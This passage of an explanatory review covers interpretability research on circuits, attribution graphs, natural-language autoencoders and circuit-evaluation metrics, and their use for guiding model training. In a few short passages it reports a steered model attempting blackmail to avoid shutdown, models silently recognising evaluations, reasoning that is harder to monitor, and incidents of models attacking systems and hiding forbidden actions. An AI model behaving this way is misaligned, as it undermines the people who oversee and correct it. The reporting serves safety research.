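To base a training decision on this result, developers would need to know where the behaviour came from. Before post-training, the base model scored 100 percent even with the harmful statements. Post-training must therefore have led to the failure, but it may have either created the mechanism or extended an existing one. Goel and colleagues do not establish which of these happened, or whether particular training examples were responsible.

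Training Haiku to stop using "refuse and redirect" might fix the multiple-choice answers but also remove refusals worth keeping. Similar interactions seem to operate when Haiku sends a user with medical symptoms to a doctor, or offers a template for a legitimate invoice to a user who asked for a fake one. The team measured the repair's effects only on its 129 questions, so the size of this risk is unknown.

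### Predicting which feature will have an effect

A model often has several features that look equally relevant to a behaviour, but only some of them affect it. In a May 2026 update, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two "green" features that both activate when a model reads a question about the colour of grass. Both respond to similar texts and directly promote similar words. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect.

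The two features have different effects because they connect to different features. The one that matters feeds into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other feeds into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the team asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

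An attribution graph covers one prompt, so this comparison needs a measure of how two features interact in general. The CLT's weights give a fixed strength V(i→j) for the direct route through the residual stream. However, with millions of features sharing the stream, many pairs have a large V even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues had therefore proposed a corrected weight, called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution):

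T(i→j) = V(i→j) × E[a(i) a(j)] / E[a(j)]

E is the average over a large body of text. If two features are never active together, the numerator is zero and the connection disappears. This also makes TWERA bad at detecting inhibition, because a feature that shuts another off will rarely be active alongside it. TWERA also leaves out any influence that travels through attention heads.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested the measure on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random ranking would average 0.5. With only the texts that most activated each feature, the score was 0.457. Adding the words that the feature directly promotes lowered it to 0.446, and adding the downstream connections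 instead lowered it to 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355.

In a group of five, a score of 0.355 puts the right feature between second and third place. The downstream connections help, but not enough for a developer to rely on the ranking without testing the features. The more important result may be that the texts that activate a feature, which people commonly use to label it, were barely better than chance at predicting what it would do. A method that suppresses a feature during training because of its label could easily target the wrong one.

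The team also tried the approach on a safety problem, using a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of talking about it. Strengthening that feature made the model attempt blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect.

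### How Anthropic uses these tools now

Reading an attribution graph takes skill and time, and Anthropic has since developed tools that produce ordinary text. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, the company credits SAEs and attribution graphs with teaching it a great deal but describes their outputs as complex and hard to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain the alternative. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation h into a written description z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

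‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model for descriptions that let the second rebuild h accurately. After training, the rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the originals.

This objective does not require the description to be true or even readable. The team first fine-tunes both models on summaries of text so that the descriptions start out as normal prose, and another penalty helps to keep them that way. The descriptions still contain false details. For a passage about a royal dynasty, an NLA's description might include a king whom the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them by other means.

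Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as something other than English. In five such conversations, each in a different language, the model represented that language well before writing anything in it. This led the team to malformed training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

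Of the work on Claude described here, this comes closest to guiding training, because developers learned from it which data was faulty. But they learned this from a written description of an activation, which didn't require explaining how the model's parts worked together. The work therefore supports the claim that interpretability can inform training, but not the narrower claim that circuit analysis can.

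NLAs also helped the auditors find cases where Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without saying so. No one can check such readings directly against the model's beliefs, but NLAs produced them more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after the team made the test prompts more realistic. In a separate exercise, AI agents with NLAs were better than agents with other tools at finding the root cause of problems researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

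On December 3, 2026, Anthropic confirmed that this change of approach went beyond one tool. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically tried to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had moved substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main aims are now to monitor misalignment that models do not put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

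One reason is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the growing need to investigate incidents in which Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic also wants to anticipate how future training will affect alignment.

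Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring the results. Newer tools fit this pattern. In October 2026, for example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the J++ lens, which reveals the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessor, the J-lens, but does not trace the connections between them.

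Circuit analysis still has a supporting role. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used attribution graphs, steering and inspection of the training data to check hypotheses from the NLAs. Goel, Kauvar and Turner expect downstream connections to help auditors decide which features are worth monitoring. Root-cause investigations may also need evidence from circuits, since a concept can be present in a model's activations without having caused its behavior.

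## Testing whether the evaluation score picks the right circuit

A search usually produces several candidate circuits, and researchers nearly always choose among them by faithfulness. To measure it, they keep the circuit, replace everything outside it, and check how closely the output matches the full model's. If the wrong candidate scores highest, a better search will not help, and a developer who trains the chosen circuit will train the wrong parts of the model.

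### What faithfulness measures

One common score uses the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

F(S) = −average of Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability the full model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability circuit S gives it with the rest of the model replaced. The sum runs over tokens and the average over prompts. A perfect match scores 0, and worse matches have negative scores.

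The other common score uses the logit difference, m. The benchmark paper *MIB* (2025) defines faithfulness as

f(S) = (m(S) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit and the full model have the same logit difference. Like normalised recovery in patching, this ratio is unstable when its denominator is small. If the full model's effect is 0.1 and the circuit's is 0.4, the ratio is 4, although the two differ by only 0.3 logits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) therefore argues for dividing the circuit's total effect over all prompts by the model's total, but this also lets an overshoot on one prompt cancel an undershoot on another.

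A circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still give a different answer. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 51 percent and "John" 49 percent. Circuit A gives Mary 49 and John 51, for a KL divergence of 0.0008. Circuit B gives Mary 90 and John 10, for a divergence of 0.49. A scores much better on KL faithfulness, even though only B gives the model's answer.

A high score shows that a circuit can reproduce the model's outputs on the test prompts under one particular ablation method. It doesn't show that the full model relies on the circuit, or that anyone understands what its parts do. The score may also change under a different test procedure. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that small, reasonable changes to the ablation method often led to significantly different scores.

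The score also depends on which connections the evaluation keeps. ACDC selects individual connections, but many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any part that has at least one selected connection. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two procedures on Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The looser procedure, which keeps the extra connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If a circuit passes only the looser test, a developer has little reason to trust its list of connections.

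### Choosing between circuits of equal size

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits. They compared only circuits of the same size, because a larger circuit tends to do better simply by keeping more of the model. They measured faithfulness, F, on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts they measured Q, the share of answers on which the circuit agreed with the full model, including the model's mistakes. If B is the better circuit by this measure and W the worse, faithfulness misranks them when

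Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

In the first experiment, the team constructed the candidate circuits themselves so that no search method could be at fault. They started from published circuits for four tasks, including Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. They then replaced some of each circuit's parts, from a single part up to 75 percent of them, with parts from outside the circuit.

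Under resampling, which takes the replacement values from other prompts, KL faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8 percent of pairs, depending on the task. On Greater-Than, the rate was 4.4 percent under resampling, 6.2 percent under mean ablation and 53.4 percent under zero ablation, which is worse than chance. The circuits wrongly ranked higher under zero ablation gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuits they were compared with.

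The second experiment compared circuits that four search methods had found for the same tasks. Three of the methods were described earlier, and the fourth, Edge-SP, learns masks for connections. The table gives the share of circuit pairs that KL faithfulness misranked, followed by the average number of percentage points of Q lost by choosing the worse circuit.

| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
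|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Using a different score barely helped. Across all four methods under resampling, KL misranked 18.0 percent of pairs, logit difference 16.4 percent and probability difference 17.6 percent. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports scores under several ablation methods rather than one, which exposes disagreements. But scores can also be wrong when they agree. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, all three of Geng and colleagues' scores ranked the worse circuit higher.

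### Why replacements can mislead

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, so replacing those signals changes the circuit's inputs. Suppose a head multiplies its task signal by a value from another part, and this value is 1 on every normal prompt. If the circuit leaves out the other part, zero ablation sets the value to 0, which removes the head's task signal. Another circuit of the same size might keep the other part but leave out a more useful one. It would score higher than the first under zero ablation but lower under resampling, which leaves the value at 1.

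To test this explanation, the team took 100 misranked pairs from the search results and restored some of the full model's original signals outside both circuits. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals, ranging from 80 percent of the available groups down to 5 percent. They counted a pair as repaired if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resampling had misranked. Restoring about 5 percent of the groups was enough for 60 pairs, typically by giving a single part its original inputs.

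The ranking therefore depends on what surrounds the circuits. The figure of 96 is less impressive than it sounds, though, because allowing up to 50 attempts makes a chance success more likely. The second set of prompts rules out selections that work only on the first, but a selection could still favour the better circuit by luck on both sets. All 100 rankings were wrong to begin with, so the experiment cannot show how often the same procedure would make a correct ranking wrong.

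### Weighing the held-out measure

The larger problem is that Q is also measured under resampling. It uses new prompts and compares answers instead of probabilities, but it still runs the circuit with signals from other prompts replacing those outside it. The jump on Greater-Than from 4.4 to 53.4 percent therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rate circuits differently, but it does not by itself show that resampling rates them correctly.

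When both measures use resampling, they may disagree for other reasons. One possible reason is that matching the model's probabilities differs from matching its answers, as with circuits A and B above. Circuit A closely matches the model's nearly even probabilities, and a developer might reasonably prefer it. The disagreement could also be due to chance. Each circuit runs three times on each of the 100 held-out prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a single changed answer moves Q by a third of a point. The average losses of 0.9 to 2.0 points under resampling amount to about three to six answers out of 300.

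Geng and colleagues defend Q by pointing out that it generally falls as more of a published circuit is replaced. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being its mechanism. Their results are a good reason to distrust zero ablation for choosing circuits, and a weaker reason to distrust resampling. Settling whether an evaluation score picks the right circuit requires models whose circuits are known in advance.

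### Models with built-in circuits

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made 86 such models. For 85 of them they began with a short program and a tool called Tracr, which compiles programs into transformers. A compiled transformer has a known circuit, but most of its weights are zero, so it is a poor stand-in for a trained model. The team therefore trained a new transformer to carry out the same computation:

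1. Assign each step of the program to a particular attention head or MLP block.
2. Replace the activation of an assigned part with its value from another input, make the matching change in the program, and penalise the transformer if the two outputs differ.
3. Replace the activation of an unassigned part in the same way, and penalise any change in the answer.
4. Penalise wrong answers when nothing is replaced.

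The team added the third step. Without it, a transformer can pass every test on its assigned parts even when unassigned parts perform some of the computation.

On 16 of these models, ACDC and EAP-IG recovered the circuits about equally well, but plain EAP did badly, probably because the models' gradients were very small. Geng and colleagues found that EAP also did badly on one of the ten InterpBench models they used. Its circuits agreed with that model on 26 percent of answers, while EAP-IG's agreed on all of them.

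Geng and colleagues also compared the built-in circuits with damaged versions of them. In one model, the built-in circuit agreed with the full model 99.9 percent of the time, yet zero ablation misranked 71.7 percent of the comparisons. The circuits it ranked higher were 61 points worse on average, a gap large enough to show that it was ranking damaged circuits above the built-in one. Resampling misranked at most 9.3 percent of such comparisons in any of the ten models, and the average loss was never more than 0.34 points.

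This supports resampling, but the test favours it. Step 3 trains the model so that replacing an unassigned part's activations with those from another input has no effect, and resampling makes this same replacement. Unassigned parts may still add a constant that the model needs, which zero ablation removes. The models are also very small, and each performs only one task. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues regard success on them as a minimum standard, because a method that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a large language model.

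### Six published circuits under stricter tests

An earlier study asked how far well-known circuits meet the ideal. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher on the task.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's.
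- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters more than an irrelevant one added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, in a small model | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation, in a small model | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
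| Greater-Than, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit scoring just 0.01 below the full model on every input would fail it, because the circuit never scores higher. Easier tests gave better results. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections, so they are clearly not arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the Greater-Than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. A developer who trained every part of the published Greater-Than circuit would therefore update much that the task does not need.

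### Recovering a known rule

Another way to judge a tool is by whether it helps someone predict what a model will do. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each on a different decision rule. For example, a rule might be that a model violates a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk exceeds 70. Each input had ten fields, and the rule used between one and four of them.

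An AI agent saw the fine-tuned model's decisions on ten inputs, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and had to work out the rule behind them. A second language model then applied the agent's guess to 90 new inputs. The team trained a third of the fine-tuned models to explain their true rule and a third to give a false one, and gave the rest no training in explanation. This variation matters because a tool can look useful when asking the model would have worked as well.

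The table shows the percentage of new decisions the agents predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
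| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching and gradients helped, while SAE features and circuit tracing did not. Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason in the scores each tool gave the fields. Whether the rule used a field explained 56 percent of the variation in the relevance patching scores but at most about 2 percent in the SAE feature scores, so the SAE scores gave little sign of which fields decided the answer.

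This result is discouraging for circuits, because the successful tools scored the input fields and did not describe any internal circuit. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples, without access to the model's internals, reached 77.1 percent when the models had no training in explanation. That beat circuit tracing, although the program had an advantage because it was designed for rules that are decision trees, as this one was.

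The comparison may be unfair to circuit tracing because it used public transcoders that were not made for the fine-tuned models, and because the agent had to interpret the output as text. However, Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on their tools. It tried 78 variants, some with SAE features, and gained only 1 to 2 points over relevance patching.

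### When several circuits are right

All these tests would be easier to interpret if each behaviour had exactly one circuit, but it may have many. Take a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. It has four hidden neurons:

| A | B | n₁: A and not B | n₂: B and not A | n₃: A or B | n₄: A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
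| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network outputs 1 if n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − n₄ is greater than ½. Setting n₃ and n₄ to zero leaves n₁ + n₂, and setting n₁ and n₂ to zero leaves n₃ − n₄. Both circuits give the right answer every time and agree perfectly with the full network, although they share no neurons and use different logic. No measure of agreement can identify one of them as "the" circuit, and the network uses both.

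Researchers call this problem non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on the same function and tested every possible circuit. They found 85 that worked perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations as logic gates for each. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the choice to one. The number of explanations rose steeply as they widened the network, but fell when they trained it on up to four functions at once. Language models are far wider but also trained on far more tasks, so these results do not show how severe the problem is for them.

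*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that large models, too, have several equally faithful circuits with little overlap. If each connection adds roughly its own amount to the output, a circuit's output is approximately the sum of those amounts. Even 40 connections have more than a trillion subsets, so many subsets must have nearly the same sum. The paper proves that such circuits exist if the model is approximately linear in this way.

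Some direct evidence comes from pretrained models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) followed up a Goodfire demonstration in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used similar two-step questions and three smaller models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets, setting the neurons in each subset to their activations from the first step of the question (such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

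Changing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the first-step answer on 28 of 32 questions. On 17 of those 28, each of two non-overlapping subsets could do this alone. Such pairs were more common when the model had low confidence in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. The experiment identifies neurons that can change an answer, which is narrower than finding a complete circuit.

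One reply is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a model. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to find inputs that would fool the model, which did not require the circuit to be the only one. Different circuits may also have much in common. Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches on the same task gave different circuits that did the same job, and they recommend keeping the connections that most searches select.

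Whether this reply holds for training depends on the developer's aim. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour has to deal with every circuit that can produce it. Improving a skill may require only one such circuit, so it matters less which one the search finds. But if many sets of components can learn the skill, a careful search for one of them is also less useful. This may be why Chen and colleagues' 800 random components learned arithmetic about as well as the 800 in the circuit.

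## Testing whether a circuit is stable and specific to its task

A faithful circuit can still be a bad target for training. If the model uses the circuit's parts for every task, updating them changes how it performs every task. If it uses different parts for different examples of the same task, training the parts used for some examples may do little for the others. Before training a circuit, a developer therefore needs to know whether the model uses its parts mainly for the intended task and whether it uses the same parts each time it performs that task.

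### Reuse and the specificity gap

Li and Subramani measured both properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). They used five models with roughly 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard ARC science questions. They searched for circuits with two of the fast methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching. They ran the study twice with each method, first with attention heads and MLP blocks as the circuit's parts and then with MLP neurons.

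For each task they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples, keeping the highest-scoring 10 percent of parts. The task circuit S consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these circuits. If Cᵢ is the circuit for example i, then

reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where the numerator counts the parts that S and Cᵢ share, and the denominator counts all the parts in Cᵢ. In Llama 3.2 3B each example's circuit has 70 components. If 62 of them belong to the task circuit, reuse is 62/70, or 89 percent.

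To measure specificity, they set each task's circuit to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples of every task. The specificity gap for task A is

gap(A) = drop(A, A) − average of drop(A, B)

where drop(A, B) is the accuracy that task A loses, in percentage points, when they remove task B's circuit, and the average runs over the five other tasks. Suppose addition loses 60 points without its own circuit, and 58, 61, 59, 57 and 60 points without the other five. The average of those five is 59, so the gap is 1 point. The addition circuit matters for addition, but so does every other task's circuit.

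Removing many parts harms almost any model, so they also removed a control set of the same size, drawn at random from outside the circuit with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses without the circuit than without the control set, as a share of its original accuracy. If accuracy falls from 100 percent to 20 percent without the circuit and to 70 percent without the control set, necessity is 0.5.

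| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Component circuits recur across examples but are barely specific to their task. Zero ablation does not explain this result, since mean ablation gave similar gaps for components (1.6 and 6.9 points) and slightly larger gaps for neurons (36.1 and 30.7 points).

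The size of the circuits explains part of the result. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and in Llama 3.2 3B it includes all 28. Removing nearly every MLP block would hurt performance on any task. A control from outside the circuit also cannot contain as many MLP blocks, so the necessity of 0.56 probably overstates how much these circuits matter. When Li and Subramani kept only 1 percent of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models, but most of that specificity was gone at 5 percent.

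A developer might try to train only the parts of one task's circuit that another's lacks. Li and Subramani tested how specific these exclusive parts are by removing only them. Removing addition's exclusive parts mostly affected addition, which lost 95 percent of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25 percent on average. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive parts harmed other tasks about as much as the task they came from, or more.

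The parts common to all six circuits seem to be general-purpose. In Llama 3.2 3B, these were 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sent 76 percent of its attention to the marker that begins every text. Another attended to whatever the task was about, such as digits in addition and names in the indirect-object task. Retraining that head to improve arithmetic could easily affect how the model handles names.

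### Why neurons do not settle the matter

Neuron circuits are much more specific but less stable. Only about 4 percent of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recur often enough to enter the task circuit. Those few neurons still have a necessity of about one half, so they may be a better training target than their low reuse suggests. But training them would probably affect other tasks too. In Gemma 2 2B, removing another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on addition, the colour questions and the science questions by 26 to 31 percent.

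SAE features did not solve the problem in Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tried them. Average reuse was 17 percent, compared with 9 percent for neurons, and specificity was about the same. The main advantage was that the circuits were smaller, averaging 226 features per task compared with 2,242 neurons.

On the indirect-object task, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 percent, but removing the highest-scoring features for each individual example cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ from sentence to sentence. If so, a developer who wanted to improve the model's choice of name would be mistaken to train the recurring features.

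Reuse can also change during training. Li and Subramani studied OLMo 2 1B, an open model with published training checkpoints, using a stricter rule that counted only components present in at least 95 percent of the examples' circuits. Reuse was 44 to 67 percent during the first 32 billion tokens of pretraining. From about 400 billion tokens until the final stage, it was at most 26 percent on any task. The model performed near chance on most of the tasks early in training, so the early figures may reflect components that it used for any text.

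### How the search changes the circuit

The two search methods disagreed about which components belong in a circuit. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number of distinct components across both. Two circuits of 50 components each that share 36 have an overlap of 36/64, or 0.56. If they share 19, the overlap is 19/81, or 0.23.

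Li and Subramani found roughly those figures. EAP-IG and relevance patching gave circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A component circuit therefore depends more on the method used to find it than on the task it is for. EAP-IG strongly favours MLP blocks, which made up more than 93 percent of its circuits in the two Gemma models. A developer who trained "the addition circuit" would update quite different weights depending on the method.

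Even with a single search method, the circuit found depends on the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They first measured the effect of every connection in GPT-2 small by patching it, rather than estimating the effect from gradients. A connection's effect varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

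Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but the search then applies a cutoff. If hundreds of connections have nearly the same average score, a slightly different sample of prompts will put different connections above the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues measured this effect by resampling each dataset 100 times, drawing prompts at random with replacement so that some appeared several times and others not at all. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of only 0.56.

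Overlap was higher when the team generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80). It seems odd that resampling the original prompts gave less stable circuits than writing new ones. One reason may be that a resampled dataset contains only about 63 percent of the original prompts, so the search averages over fewer distinct prompts. The averages also cover different tasks, because the team did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement.

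Changing the settings made an even bigger difference. One test on the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model changed both how EAP-IG combined scores across prompts and what it used as a replacement value. The new circuit's overlap with the old one was only 0.09, although each matched the full model's answer on about 80 percent of examples. Some of the other comparisons are weak evidence about whether good circuits are stable, because the circuits they compared were poor. On the indirect-object task, the same model's circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of examples.

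Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample their data at least 100 times and report the average overlap between the resulting circuits, and how the circuit changes under other reasonable settings. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Their own circuits average well below this.

A better scoring method can reduce some of the noise. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher trace part of it to a shortcut in EAP-IG, which multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation. This gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, even if the activation hardly moves during some steps and jumps during others. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies each gradient by the change during its own step:

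score = g₁(a₁ − a₀) + g₂(a₂ − a₁) + …

where aₖ is the activation after step k and gₖ is the gradient during that step. Suppose an activation moves from 0 to 0.2 and then to 1, and the output rises with a slope of 5 up to 0.2 and stays flat after that. The true change in the output is 5 × 0.2 = 1. EAP-IG gives 1 × (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, while CEAP gives 5 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the resulting circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful, so its main benefit is repeatability.

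### How the wording changes the circuit

Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that the model itself uses different parts for different templates, so CEAP does not help when the wording changes. They searched GPT-2 small for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped heavily within a group but hardly at all between groups. This is compatible with the 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because that figure excludes the agreement task and compares circuits averaged over whole datasets.

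In one test, the team applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to a prompt that began "The teachers the parent". In the full model, the right verb form for this prompt was 12 percentage points more probable than the wrong one. With the first prompt's circuit, the wrong form was 22 points more probable. The circuits for the two prompts were similar in size but had an overlap of only 0.13. The test covered only one pair of prompts, but a developer who strengthened the first circuit to improve grammar could make the model's grammar worse on sentences like the second.

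Training a model with sparse weights did not make its circuits overlap more across templates. In the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues built to have small circuits, circuits for closing a string with the right quotation mark overlapped by 0.31 across templates, compared with 0.37 in the closest dense model. Overlap between templates rose as the team allowed fewer nonzero weights, but so did overlap between different tasks. The increase may therefore come from parts that are used in several tasks.

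The abstract for the ICML version of the paper says it is impossible to find one circuit that explains and controls a task in every wording. The abstract of the full paper says only that this "may be challenging". The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the experiments cover a few templates in small models and can't rule out a common core in others.

Rai, Geva and Yao tested larger models in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task. In one task, entity binding, the model reads which object is in each box and then names the object in one of them. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, wherever the model could do the task.

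They then ran each circuit on the other variants of its task. They counted a circuit as transferring if it was about as faithful on the new variant as the circuit found for that variant, allowing for sampling noise. The table shows the number of pairs of variants across all the models.

| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
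| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. Changing only the position of the requested item could make a large difference. In Qwen, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. Complete failure was rare, though. One-way transfer may mean that one variant requires everything the other does and more. A developer could reduce the risk that a circuit won't transfer by searching for it on the hardest variants, if the circuits found there are the ones that transfer.

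Searching for a circuit on a mixture of prompts does not guard against this problem either. Rai, Geva and Yao combined addition and entity-binding prompts in one dataset and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Found on addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Found on entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Found on the mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

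The mixed circuit did well on both tasks, but it was largely the two separate circuits combined. Of its connections, 28 percent appeared in both separate circuits and 70 percent appeared in only one. A circuit can therefore score high on faithfulness even when it contains two mechanisms. The team proposes grouping examples by their attribution scores before searching for a circuit for each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses about which examples share a mechanism.

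The addition circuit can fail on entity binding even though the specificity gap for components is tiny, because the two studies tested different things. Rai, Geva and Yao kept particular connections and checked whether they could do another task alone, while Li and Subramani removed whole components. Two tasks can depend on the same MLP block but connect it to different components. The component result matters more for training because a connection has no weights of its own. To change a connection, a developer has to update the component at one end, which also affects that component's other connections.

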